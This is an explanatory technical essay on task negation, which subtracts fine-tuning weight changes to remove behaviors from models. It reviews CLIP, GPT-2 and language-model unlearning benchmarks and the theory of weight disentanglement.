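# Why subtracting a task vector removes a behavior with limited collateral damage

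## What it means to subtract a task vector, and how the result is scored

Task arithmetic changes what a trained neural network can do by adding and subtracting sets of weights. Weights are the numbers, from millions to many billions, that determine the network's output for a given input. Developers first set them by pre-training, a long run on a large and general body of data. They can then adjust them by fine-tuning, a much shorter run on data for one task. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" for the change in weights that fine-tuning produces. Adding a task vector to a model's weights tends to make the model better at the task. Subtracting it makes the model worse at the task, and in the paper's tests the model kept most of its measured performance on other tasks.

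### The vector and the subtraction

Write θ0 for the pre-trained weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ0

taken number by number, so that τ has one entry for every weight in the network. Task negation subtracts a scaled copy of this vector from the original model:

θ_new = θ0 − λτ

The scaling coefficient λ is a positive number that sets the size of the step.

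Suppose a network had only two weights. Pre-training set them to θ0 = (0.50, −0.20), and fine-tuning moved them to θ_ft = (0.60, −0.10). Both weights rose by 0.10, so τ = (0.10, 0.10). With λ = 0.5, subtracting λτ from θ0 lowers each weight by 0.05 and leaves (0.45, −0.25). Adding all of τ to θ0 would reproduce the fine-tuned model.

All of these models lie on one straight line through weight space. Earlier researchers found that performance on the fine-tuning task rises steadily from θ0 to θ_ft, and that accuracy on unrelated tasks can stay high along the way. Negation extrapolates in the other direction, past θ0 and away from θ_ft. No training run has passed through (0.45, −0.25), so the edit relies on the trend between θ0 and θ_ft continuing beyond θ0.

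To remove a behavior this way, someone must first train a copy of the model to do more of it, and the effect of the subtraction depends on how much that training strengthens the behavior. Ilharco and colleagues found that where fine-tuning had improved a task only slightly, subtracting the vector also hurt the task only slightly. They consider this a limitation of the method because a behavior is harder to remove when the model already shows it strongly.

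The arithmetic also needs the two sets of weights to match entry by entry. As Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, point out, the operations make sense only when every vector comes from the same pre-trained model. (They write δ for the task vector; other papers write α for the coefficient.)

### Why the result is surprising

Subtracting a task vector changes every weight that fine-tuning changed, whether or not that weight matters for the task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after each stage of their training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own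 outputs, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. Most research on task negation uses supervised fine-tuning, so the subtraction changes most of the model's weights. Subtracting a task vector produced by reinforcement learning would change far fewer.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model is unlike a database: nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and delete it. One would therefore expect a change to almost all the weights to damage abilities more or less indiscriminately, and a random change does roughly that. When Ilharco and colleagues replaced the task vector with random numbers, scaled to the same size in each layer, image models lost a few points of accuracy on the target task and on everything else they measured. The direction of the task vector must therefore matter, and explaining task negation requires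 explaining what is special about that direction.

### The models in the standard tests

Most of the evidence on images comes from CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Both were trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, so that each picture's numbers would be close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To sort pictures into ten kinds of land use, for example, a user writes one short text for each kind, and CLIP assigns each picture to the text whose numbers are most similar.

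This design suits task arithmetic because CLIP can attempt a new classification task without any training on it, so the pre-trained model already has an ability to lose. Fine-tuning also adds no parts to the network, so θ0 can be subtracted from θ_ft weight by weight. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight datasets: car models, textures, satellite images of land, aerial scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and general scenes. Each run lasted 2,000 steps with 128 images per step. They froze the classification layer that the text encoder produces from the class names, so the task vector covers only the image encoder.

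The score for these models is accuracy, the share of test images assigned to the correct class. For negation, the relevant baseline is the accuracy of the pre-trained model, which had no special training on the task. A drop from the fine-tuned model's accuracy to that baseline would mean only that the fine-tuning had been undone.

For text, the usual example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on 40GB of text to predict the next word, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation. To make it less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on the most toxic comments in Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They generated 1,000 pieces of text with the edited model, using a prompt chosen to provoke toxic output ("I don't care if this is controversial"), and scored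 them with a toxicity classifier.

A toxicity classifier is a trained model that estimates how human raters would label a comment. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* reports that raters for the training data marked a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and somewhat likely to drive people out of a discussion. Detoxify, the classifier in the GPT-2 test, depends heavily on individual words. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* gives the example of someone who is tired of writing "this stupid essay", which scores 99.70% for toxicity. The same sentence without "stupid" scores 0.05%. A language model could therefore score much better merely by no longer using insults. The training data and the test also overlap somewhat, because two of Detoxify's three versions were trained at least partly on Civil Comments,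 the dataset used to make the task vector.

A model can avoid toxic text by producing gibberish, so the test also needs a measure of fluency. This is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) after seeing the tokens before it:

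perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

Here t is the number of tokens, and a lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely candidates. The score depends a good deal on how it is measured. In Hugging Face's worked example, GPT-2 Large gets 19.44 on a text split into separate blocks and 16.44 on the same text split into overlapping blocks. Perplexities from different papers are therefore hard to compare, but a before-and-after comparison within one set-up is sound.

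### Target tasks, control tasks and the choice of λ

The target task is the task or behavior the edit is meant to remove. A control task is one the edit should not affect, and worse performance on it counts as collateral damage. For CLIP, the control is ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects and animals. For GPT-2, it is perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The target and control tasks overlap somewhat. ImageNet, the control, includes minivans, jeeps and limousines, and one of the targets is telling car models apart. Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from the control for the two most affected targets, cars and scenes, and saw no large difference.

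Each value of λ gives a model with different amounts of damage to the target and the control, so the experimenter has to choose one. For CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and took the largest that kept at least 95% of the pre-trained model's accuracy on the control task. For GPT-2, they used steps of 0.1 and took the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

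The largest CLIP model tested starts at 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the rule allows it to fall to about 71.7%. The large GPT-2 starts at a perplexity of 16.4, so the allowed rise of 0.5 is about 3%. The small GPT-2 starts at 25.2, so the same rise is only about 2%, which makes the test slightly stricter for the weaker model.

The rule caps the measured collateral damage in advance. If a table shows that a CLIP model kept 95% or more of its ImageNet accuracy after negation, that is a condition the researchers imposed when they chose λ, and a useless vector would give much the same figure. The finding is how much of the target ability disappears within that limit. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) explicitly report the lowest target accuracy they could reach while keeping 95% of the control accuracy, which suggests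 that the rule is still standard for CLIP.

The cap also applies only to the control task that the researchers chose. An edited CLIP model could, for example, lose its ability to read text in photographs and keep its ImageNet score. Because the cap is on average accuracy, the model could also get much worse at recognizing a few ImageNet classes and stay within the cap, as long as its accuracy on the others remained high enough.

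One can also reverse the 95% rule by fixing the amount of forgetting and setting no limit on the damage. For robot-control models, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, chose the smallest coefficient that brought success on the target skill to zero, then measured the effect on other skills. This is the more natural choice for anyone who needs a behavior gone, since the 95% rule doesn't ensure that the target falls far enough.

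### Lower scores, stopped behaviors and erased knowledge

Researchers describe task negation as "forgetting" or "unlearning", but these words can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the model scores lower on a particular test. A stronger one is that the model no longer shows the behavior, even on inputs outside the test, including those written to elicit it. The words can also mean that the knowledge is erased, so the weights no longer contain what the model needed for the ability.

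A model can score very low on a task and still retain information about it. A model that couldn't recognize digits at all would get about 10% on a balanced test with ten digits, whichever answers it favored. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, the largest CLIP model got 2.69% on handwritten digits after negation. A model can be wrong that often only if its answers still depend on which digit is in the picture, which is evidence that some of the relevant information survived the edit.

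Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make a related point in *Position*, that a lower score is not always better for language models. A model that had never seen the unwanted data might still give partly correct answers, while one that refuses every question scores near zero without having lost anything. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for edits that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified part of its data, and use words such as "suppression" or "refusal" for other edits.

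That standard is difficult to apply to task negation. CLIP learned to read digits from unidentified images among the 400 million in its pre-training data, and the task vector is made from a separate dataset of digit images. Because the subtraction doesn't correspond to any specified set of pre-training data, there is no obvious retrained model to compare with. It is more workable to distinguish suppression from erasure by what remains of the ability. In suppression, the model stops showing the ability, but its weights still contain what it needs for it. Erasure means that the ability is gone, so regaining it is as hard as learning it would be for a model that never had it. A relearning test, which briefly fine-tunes the edited model, can help to tell the two apart.

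Papers define erasure differently, so the same edited model can count as erased under one definition and suppressed under another. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning would recover some of it. Under the definition above, an ability that returns that easily was suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a level in between, where the knowledge inside the model is weaker but still present. Output scores alone cannot show which of these has happened, as Jang (2026) argues in *Suppression or Deletion* after finding that most of the 12 unlearning methods tested on image classifiers left the supposedly deleted features recoverable.

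The difference matters most for the uses Ilharco and colleagues had in mind. They suggest negation for making language models less toxic, where stopping the behavior may be enough, but also for complying with regulations and preventing a classifier from recognizing faces. If someone can download the edited model and fine-tune it, a low score on a face-recognition test is weak protection for the people in the pictures.

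## Benchmark results: how much is forgotten and what it costs

Ilharco and colleagues published the first results for task negation in 2022. Their models are old and small by current standards, but researchers still use the method as a baseline. They edited a separate copy of each model for each of eight target tasks. In the largest CLIP model they tested, ViT-L/14, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks by 45.8 points, from 64.8% to 19.0%. Average accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell by 2.6 points, from 75.5% to 72.9%.

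Subtracting task vectors reduced target-task accuracy less in the two smaller CLIP models than in the largest, while ImageNet accuracy fell by about the same amount. In ViT-B/16, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 55.2% to 21.3%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.4%. In ViT-B/32, the target average fell from 48.3% to 24.0%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.9%. The largest model had the highest target average of the three before subtraction and the lowest afterward.

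### Comparison with other weight changes

For comparison, a random vector of the same size as the task vector lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet by the same 2.6 points, but on the target tasks by only 3.9 points. The task vector lowered accuracy on those tasks by nearly twelve times as much. The ImageNet losses are equal mostly because of the 95% rule for choosing λ, so the comparison is fair.

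As λ grows, subtracting a task vector at first lowers accuracy on the target task quickly while accuracy on ImageNet stays high, so some values of λ reduce target accuracy a lot and ImageNet accuracy only a little. Ilharco and colleagues found no such values for a random vector, which lowers both accuracies together.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tests gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the target task, so that it learns to give wrong answers. This reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy to 3.9% on the target tasks, but also to 16.3% on ImageNet. The two smaller models fell below 1% on ImageNet. Gradient ascent is destructive because the loss has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it and changing the weights long after the model has lost the task.

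This comparison is kinder to task negation than it should be, because the researchers scaled the task vector to limit the damage and used the gradient-ascent model at full strength. In an appendix, they scaled gradient ascent too. If θ_ga stands for the weights after gradient ascent, the mixed model is

θ_new = θ0 + λ(θ_ga − θ0)

with λ between 0 and 1. Models partway along this line kept far more of their ImageNet accuracy, and they offered a better trade-off between forgetting and damage than task negation did. Subtracting a task vector is therefore not the best edit even among the few in the original paper. Its advantage is convenience, since it works with any fine-tuned copy of the model that someone has already made. The result also means that an explanation of task negation has more to cover: a short step towards a ruined model can be about as selective as a step away from a good one.

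### Toxic text from GPT-2

In GPT-2 Large, subtracting the task vector cut the share of toxic texts in 1,000 samples from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The fine-tuned copy that supplied the task vector produced toxic text 57% of the time. A random vector changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic texts but raised perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer predict ordinary English.

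The most practical alternative to subtraction is to fine-tune the model on harmless comments. Ilharco and colleagues did this with comments whose toxicity rating was below 0.2. Toxic texts fell to 1.8% and perplexity rose to 17.2, both worse than with subtraction. However, the difference in toxic texts, 18 versus 8 in samples of 1,000, is at the edge of what chance could produce.

Subtracting the task vector had less effect on the smaller versions of GPT-2. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. In the small model, a random vector gave 3.2%, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

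These figures come from one prompt and one toxicity classifier. As a check, the researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts designed to measure toxic output, and scored the results with a different classifier, the Perspective API. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them, which makes the test harder because one toxic continuation is enough for a bad score. Toxicity in GPT-2 Large fell again with little change in perplexity, but much of the toxicity remained on a set of 1,200 especially challenging prompts.

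### Which tasks resist subtraction

Results vary widely between the tasks behind the CLIP average of 19.0%. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-L/14. Before any edit, the model's ImageNet accuracy was 75.5%.

| Target task | Before | After fine-tuning | After subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.69 | 74.9 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.45 | 72.2 |
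| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.71 | 72.7 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.33 | 73.3 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 | 72.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Car models (Cars) | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| General scenes (SUN397) | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 72.6 |

Digit recognition was the easiest task to remove, and removing it did the least damage to ImageNet accuracy. The model lost almost all its accuracy on digits but only 0.6 points on ImageNet, well short of the permitted loss of about 3.8 points. The search for λ probably reached its maximum of 1 before it reached the limit on damage. Recognition of general scenes was the hardest to remove, and the model still classified about half of them correctly.

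Cars and general scenes kept the most accuracy, and their pictures are also the most similar to those in ImageNet, the control. This overlap seems to explain little of the retained accuracy. When Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from the control, accuracy after subtraction stayed at 32.0% on cars and fell only from 50.8% to 48.1% on scenes. Overlap could protect a target because forgetting it would also lower the control score, and the 95% rule would stop the subtraction early.

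Shared classes therefore explain little of the resistance. The test doesn't rule out overlap in the visual features the model uses to recognize, for example, a church and a teapot. Removing classes from the control can change how much of the task vector is subtracted, but not the vector itself.

The gain from fine-tuning is a better guide to how much subtraction removes, since the two tend to rise and fall together. In ViT-L/14, general scenes had both the smallest gain from fine-tuning, at 14.1 points, and the smallest loss from subtraction, at 17.5. The researchers suggest that when fine-tuning has little left to improve, the task vector is a less clear direction for improving the model, so reversing it is also a less clear direction for making the model worse.

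A strong starting ability makes removal harder on average, but there are large exceptions. Fine-tuning added 15.0 points on cars and 48.7 on traffic signs, yet subtraction removed about 45 points from each, partly because the model began at 50.6% on traffic signs and could not lose more than that. CLIP was already good at reading digits, and fine-tuning added only 23.4 points, but subtraction removed 73.7.

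Model size also seems to matter. Training on toxic comments raised toxic output more in GPT-2 Small (from 3.7% to 62.9%) than in GPT-2 Large (from 4.8% to 57%). Subtraction worked less well on the small model, although its larger increase alone would suggest the opposite.

Two further image tasks follow the pattern more closely. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to read the words printed over a photograph instead of naming the scene behind them. Subtracting the resulting task vector greatly reduced reading accuracy with little change on ImageNet, especially in the larger models. They also fine-tuned CLIP to recognize faces, using close to a million pictures of about a thousand celebrities. This training improved accuracy only slightly, and subtraction removed less of the ability than it did for reading. That weakness matters because the researchers had suggested removing face recognition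 for ethical reasons. For behaviors that a model already shows strongly, they recommend the scaled gradient-ascent edit instead.

### Forgetting memorized books and news articles

A language model that has memorized a text shows the behavior to be removed about as strongly as it can. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for this case. It trains language models with 7 billion weights on two sets of text: a forget set, which the edit should make the model forget, and a retain set, which the model should still know. A reference model trained only on the retain set shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the forget set. In the News version, both sets consist of BBC articles. In the Books version, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan wiki about it.

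MUSE measures verbatim recall by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one. The score, called ROUGE, measures the overlap in wording from 0 to 100. It measures knowledge in the same way, by comparing the model's answers to questions with the correct answers. A further test concerns privacy: can an attacker tell that the forget set was in the training data? Models usually find text they have trained on less surprising than new text, and the attack exploits this. The benchmark expresses the result as

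PrivLeak = (AUC of edited model − AUC of reference model) / AUC of reference model

AUC measures how well the attack separates the forget set from unseen text. In MUSE, an AUC of about 0.5 is chance level, and a value near 0 means the attack identifies the forget set almost perfectly. The ideal PrivLeak is 0, while −100% means the forget set is still fully recognizable. Large positive values mean the forget set is less familiar to the model than unseen text, which also lets an attacker identify it.

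To make the task vector, Lee and colleagues trained the model for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on the forget set, which it had already learned. They then subtracted the full resulting change in weights from the original model (λ = 1).

| Measure | News: before | News: after subtraction | News: reference | Books: before | Books: after subtraction | Books: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
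| Verbatim recall, forget set | 58.4 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 14.3 |
| Knowledge, forget set | 63.9 | 66.2 | 33.1 | 59.4 | 52.4 | 28.9 |
| Knowledge, retain set | 55.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| PrivLeak (%) | −99.8 | −99.8 | 0 | −57.5 | −57.5 | 0 |

Subtracting the task vector had almost no effect, so it also caused little collateral damage. The edited model could still continue passages from Harry Potter nearly word for word, and it answered questions about the news articles slightly better than before. The paper's introduction calls task vectors "especially effective" at removing memorized content, but its measurements contradict this.

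Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, repeated the procedure and got the same outcome. Verbatim recall of the books went from 99.7 to 98.9. Recall of the news articles rose from 56.3 to 66.7, so the edit made memorization of the articles worse. They conclude that the method "fails completely" on both sets. *RA²* (2026) reports the same task vector scores as Lee and colleagues, which suggests that these are the earlier measurements and not a third test.

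*Nullify* (2026) reports slightly different figures for News, with 59 for knowledge of the forget set, 48 for the retain set and a PrivLeak of −100. Under MUSE's definition, a large negative PrivLeak means too little forgetting, although *Nullify* describes the −100 as overcorrection. The unedited model in the same comparison scores a similar −98.7.

Newer methods do much better on this benchmark. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's activations while it runs. On News, this brought verbatim recall to 19.9 and PrivLeak to −1.0, with a retain score of 55.3. Low scores on the forget set can be misleading, however, because MUSE doesn't measure whether the model still writes coherent text. Gradient ascent scored a seemingly perfect 0 on recall and knowledge of the forget set, but it also scored 0 on the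 retain set because it had wrecked the model.

Subtraction likely fails here, though it worked on CLIP, because the model could already reproduce the books almost perfectly before fine-tuning. It had little left to learn from ten more epochs, so the resulting vector may mostly reflect overfitting. The fixed coefficient may also have contributed, since Lee and colleagues did not look for a larger λ that would have removed more.

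In another experiment on the Books data, stronger forgetting came with a loss of knowledge the model was meant to keep. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) applied a task vector to OLMo-2-7B, an open language model that had memorized the books less thoroughly. Verbatim recall fell from 49 to 13, slightly below the reference model's 17, but the score for knowledge of the retain set also fell, from 62 to 48. PrivLeak was still −84%, which means an attacker could still tell that the model had trained on the books.

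### Forgetting fictional authors

TOFU, another common benchmark, uses 200 invented authors, so a model can only learn about them from the benchmark's training data. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them and remember the rest. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each answer as closest to the truth, to a false alternative or to the answer of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. Human checkers agreed with its classifications in 96% of 200 cases.

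Their task-vector baseline combines subtraction with adding back a vector trained on authors the model should remember, using a coefficient of at least 0.5 in the settings they tried. This should reduce collateral damage, so plain subtraction might well do worse than the following figures.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the damage grew quickly with the number of authors to forget. Before the edit, the model gave acceptable answers to 98% of questions about the authors it was meant to remember. This fell to 94% after it forgot 1% of the authors, to 79% after 5% and to 46% after 10%. The larger Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 100% to 51% in the 10% test. In both models, this was the worst result for remembered authors among all the methods compared. OLMo-2-7B still gave acceptable answers to 82% of questions about remembered authors, but it avoided the true answer on only 53% of questions about forgotten ones,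 compared with 99% for a model never trained on them.

The damage was mostly to knowledge similar to what was being removed. TOFU also has a score for general knowledge, based on real authors and facts about the world. In the 10% test, the small Llama model's general score fell only from 0.52 to 0.48, but it lost more than half of its acceptable answers about the authors it was supposed to remember. The general score alone would have made the collateral damage look small. The CLIP experiments used a control fairly distant from most of the targets, and a closer one, such as a second set of digits or traffic signs, might have shown much larger losses.

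TOFU's standard measure of forgetting can also be misleading. It tests whether the edited model's outputs can be statistically distinguished from those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors, and a value near 1 means they cannot. The small Llama model scored 0.86 in the 10% test, close to ideal, despite the damage to its other answers. Rezaei and colleagues chose their coefficients using a combination of scores and set no limit on how much performance could drop on the remembered authors. A rule like the one for CLIP would have preserved more of the model's knowledge of those authors, but the model would probably have forgotten less.

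They attribute the weak results to the vector's starting point. They argue that fine-tuning a model that has already learned the forget set mixes the new training with what the model had already learned, so the vector is a noisy estimate of how the data changed the weights. They instead fine-tuned a saved copy of the model from before it was trained on the authors, and subtracted the resulting vector from the current model. The small Llama model then avoided the true answer on 81% of questions about forgotten authors and kept 85% on the remembered ones. With the ordinary task vector, the figures were 85% and 46%. Both versions could add back a vector for the remembered authors, so the starting point is the main difference between them. Changing the vector itself can also help. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its refined version beats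 training-based methods on the harder TOFU tests.

The starting point mattered even more when the unwanted data were false. In RESTOR, a benchmark for removing misinformation, researchers train a model on incorrect documents about well-known entities and then try to restore what it knew before. The incorrect documents lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about those entities from 64.8% to 44.3%. An ordinary task vector raised it only to 44.5%, while a vector from a copy of the model saved before the unwanted training raised it to 64.0%. Developers often keep the earlier copy this method requires, but people who download a finished model may not have one.

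## Theory: weight directions that change the output only on some inputs

In the CLIP tests, subtracting a task vector reduced accuracy far more on the target task than on ImageNet, even though it changed most of the image encoder's weights. The usual explanation, proposed by Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, is that moving the weights along a task vector changes the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. They named this property weight disentanglement and argued that it is the only condition task arithmetic requires.

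### The definition

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for the input x. Task 1 has a task vector τ1 and a set of inputs D1, such as pictures of traffic signs. Task 2 has τ2 and D2, and so on up to task T. No input belongs to more than one task. Each vector also has a coefficient α, which is positive for addition and negative for subtraction, so subtracting λτ means setting α to −λ. The network is weight disentangled for these tasks if

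f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) = g0(x) + g1(x; α1τ1) + … + gT(x; αTτT)

Here g1 depends only on task 1's vector and is zero for inputs outside D1. The terms for the other tasks follow the same pattern. The remaining term, g0, is zero on all the tasks' inputs and equals the original model's output everywhere else.

At most one term on the right can be nonzero for a given input. For a traffic sign, the edited model therefore gives the same output as it would with the traffic-sign vector alone. For a picture outside all the tasks, it gives the original model's output. The terms can depend on the weights in any way, whereas a linearized model's output must change in proportion to the change in weights.

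The property can hold even if every weight matters for every task. Take again a network with two weights, θ0 = (0.50, −0.20), and a task vector τ = (0.10, 0.10). Suppose its answers about digits depend only on the sum of the weights, which is 0.30, and its answers about cars only on the first weight minus the second, which is 0.70. Subtracting half of τ gives (0.45, −0.25). The sum falls to 0.20, but the difference is still 0.70, so the answers about cars stay the same even though both of the weights they depend on have changed.

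### What a single subtraction needs

A single subtraction uses one task vector, so the definition reduces to

f(x; θ0 − λτ) = f(x; θ0) for every input x outside D

where D is the set of the target task's inputs. Shi and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, derive the same condition for unlearning, with D as the data to forget. If it held exactly, accuracy on a control task with no inputs in D could not change at all. The CLIP models did lose a little accuracy on ImageNet, so the condition holds only approximately.

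This condition explains why subtraction spares the control task, but not why the target task fails. It doesn't restrict outputs on inputs in D, so a model could satisfy it and still do well on the target task after subtraction. For example, a task vector of all zeros would satisfy it and remove nothing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that a disentangled model can perform well or badly on any given task. The failed attempt to remove the Harry Potter books is close to the all-zeros case, since the model forgot little of the books and lost little of its other abilities.

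In the two-weight network, lowering the sum from 0.30 to 0.20 makes the network worse at digits only if the trend from fine-tuning continues beyond θ0. Disentanglement limits which inputs subtraction can affect, but it gives no reason to expect worse performance on them.

The choice of D matters too. If D contained only the images in one digit dataset, the condition would require the edited model to keep recognizing handwritten digits from every other source. Removing the ability entirely requires a D that includes all handwritten digits, and the definition gives no rule for deciding which images belong in that set.

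### Measuring interference between tasks

To measure how far a model departs from the definition, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compare two tasks at a time. Their disentanglement error, ξ, is the sum of two shares:

ξ(α1, α2) = share of D1 where f(x; θ0 + α1τ1) ≠ f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2)
+ share of D2 where f(x; θ0 + α2τ2) ≠ f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2)

Here f is the predicted class. Each share is the fraction of predictions on one task that change when the other task's vector is also present. The error is 0 if the vectors do not interfere and 2 if every prediction changes.

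A single subtraction corresponds to α1 = −λ and α2 = 0. The share for D1 is then zero, because the two models being compared are identical. The remaining term is the share of task 2's inputs on which subtracting λτ1 changes the predicted class. This measures collateral damage directly and more strictly than accuracy does, since it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

The published heatmaps show the error, estimated from 2,048 test images per dataset, on a 20-by-20 grid of coefficients from −3 to 3. The grid includes negative coefficients, but its 20 evenly spaced values skip zero. The nearest values are about ±0.16, so the maps only approximate subtracting a single task vector, which requires the other coefficient to be zero.

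In CLIP ViT-B/32, the error is low in a small region around θ0 and rises when both coefficients exceed 1. The region surrounds θ0, so it should cover small subtractions as well as small additions, but the paper discusses large coefficients only on the positive side. The region is larger in larger CLIP models. This fits the benchmark results, where subtraction worked best on the largest model. T5, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on film reviews and question answering, also has a low-error region around its pre-trained weights.

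*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) gives newer maps for ViT-B/16. When the models are linearized and given extra training to reduce interference, most of the remaining error is at coefficients above 1. The paper treats equal coefficients as the most relevant case because people usually add vectors with equal coefficients. For subtraction, the relevant region is where one coefficient is negative and the other is near zero.

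Some low-error region around θ0 is unavoidable, because all the models in the comparison are identical when both coefficients are zero, and very small weight changes flip few predictions in any well-trained network. The region matters only if it is large enough to contain the step that removes the target, and the heatmaps do not show at what point the target fails.

Park and Cho took task vectors from one model, converted them for use in another and subtracted them there, which is harder than ordinary negation. At λ = 0.5, the target task lost 23.0 points on average, while the two controls, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a collection of small photographs in 100 classes), lost 1.7 and 1.0. At λ = 1, the losses were 35.2, 6.7 and 4.5 points. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 therefore removed only 12.2 more points from the target but another 5.0 from ImageNet, about three times what ImageNet had lost at λ =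 0.5. Beyond λ = 1, the target and the controls declined in parallel, so the subtraction was no longer selective. Vectors made from the same model produced the same forgetting with about half the damage to the controls.

### Where the property comes from

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested whether all deep networks have this property or only pre-trained ones. They started from randomly initialized networks with the same architecture as CLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the eight image tasks. They then added all eight task vectors to the random starting weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

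| Model | Random weights | Fine-tuned on one task | After adding all eight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 |

A randomly initialized ViT-B/32 scored 48.5% when it learned the tasks separately, but adding the task vectors left it scoring about the same as before any training. With pre-trained weights, addition raised the same architecture's score from 48.4% to 71.4%. The two smaller random networks could learn the individual tasks, so an inability to learn them cannot explain why addition failed. The random ViT-B/32 also had a high disentanglement error for every pair of tasks in the published maps. The researchers conclude that networks acquire weight disentanglement during pre-training.

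This is indirect evidence about subtraction. Subtracting a vector from a random network would be uninformative, because the network's accuracy is only 5.3% and can hardly fall further. Adding eight vectors is also a harder test than subtracting one, since each vector can interfere with seven other tasks. The disentanglement error involves only two vectors, so it is closer to a single subtraction.

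A model can have a low-error region around its pre-trained weights without being pre-trained on captions, as CLIP was. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) compared CLIP with image models pre-trained on labeled images or on images alone, and found such a region in all of them. The effect was strongest in CLIP and weakest in the models trained on images alone.

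However, adding task vectors improved average accuracy by only 0 to 3.6 points, and the best coefficients were between 0 and 0.15. These models need a new classification layer for each task, and training only that layer already gave most of the accuracy. A model can thus have a visible low-error region and still gain little from task arithmetic. Hazimeh and colleagues did not test subtraction, which might need much larger steps to remove a task.

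Nobody has explained how pre-training produces the property. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes the random-weights experiment, describes this question as unanswered. The property could depend on the variety of the data, the training objective or both.

### Explanation or restatement

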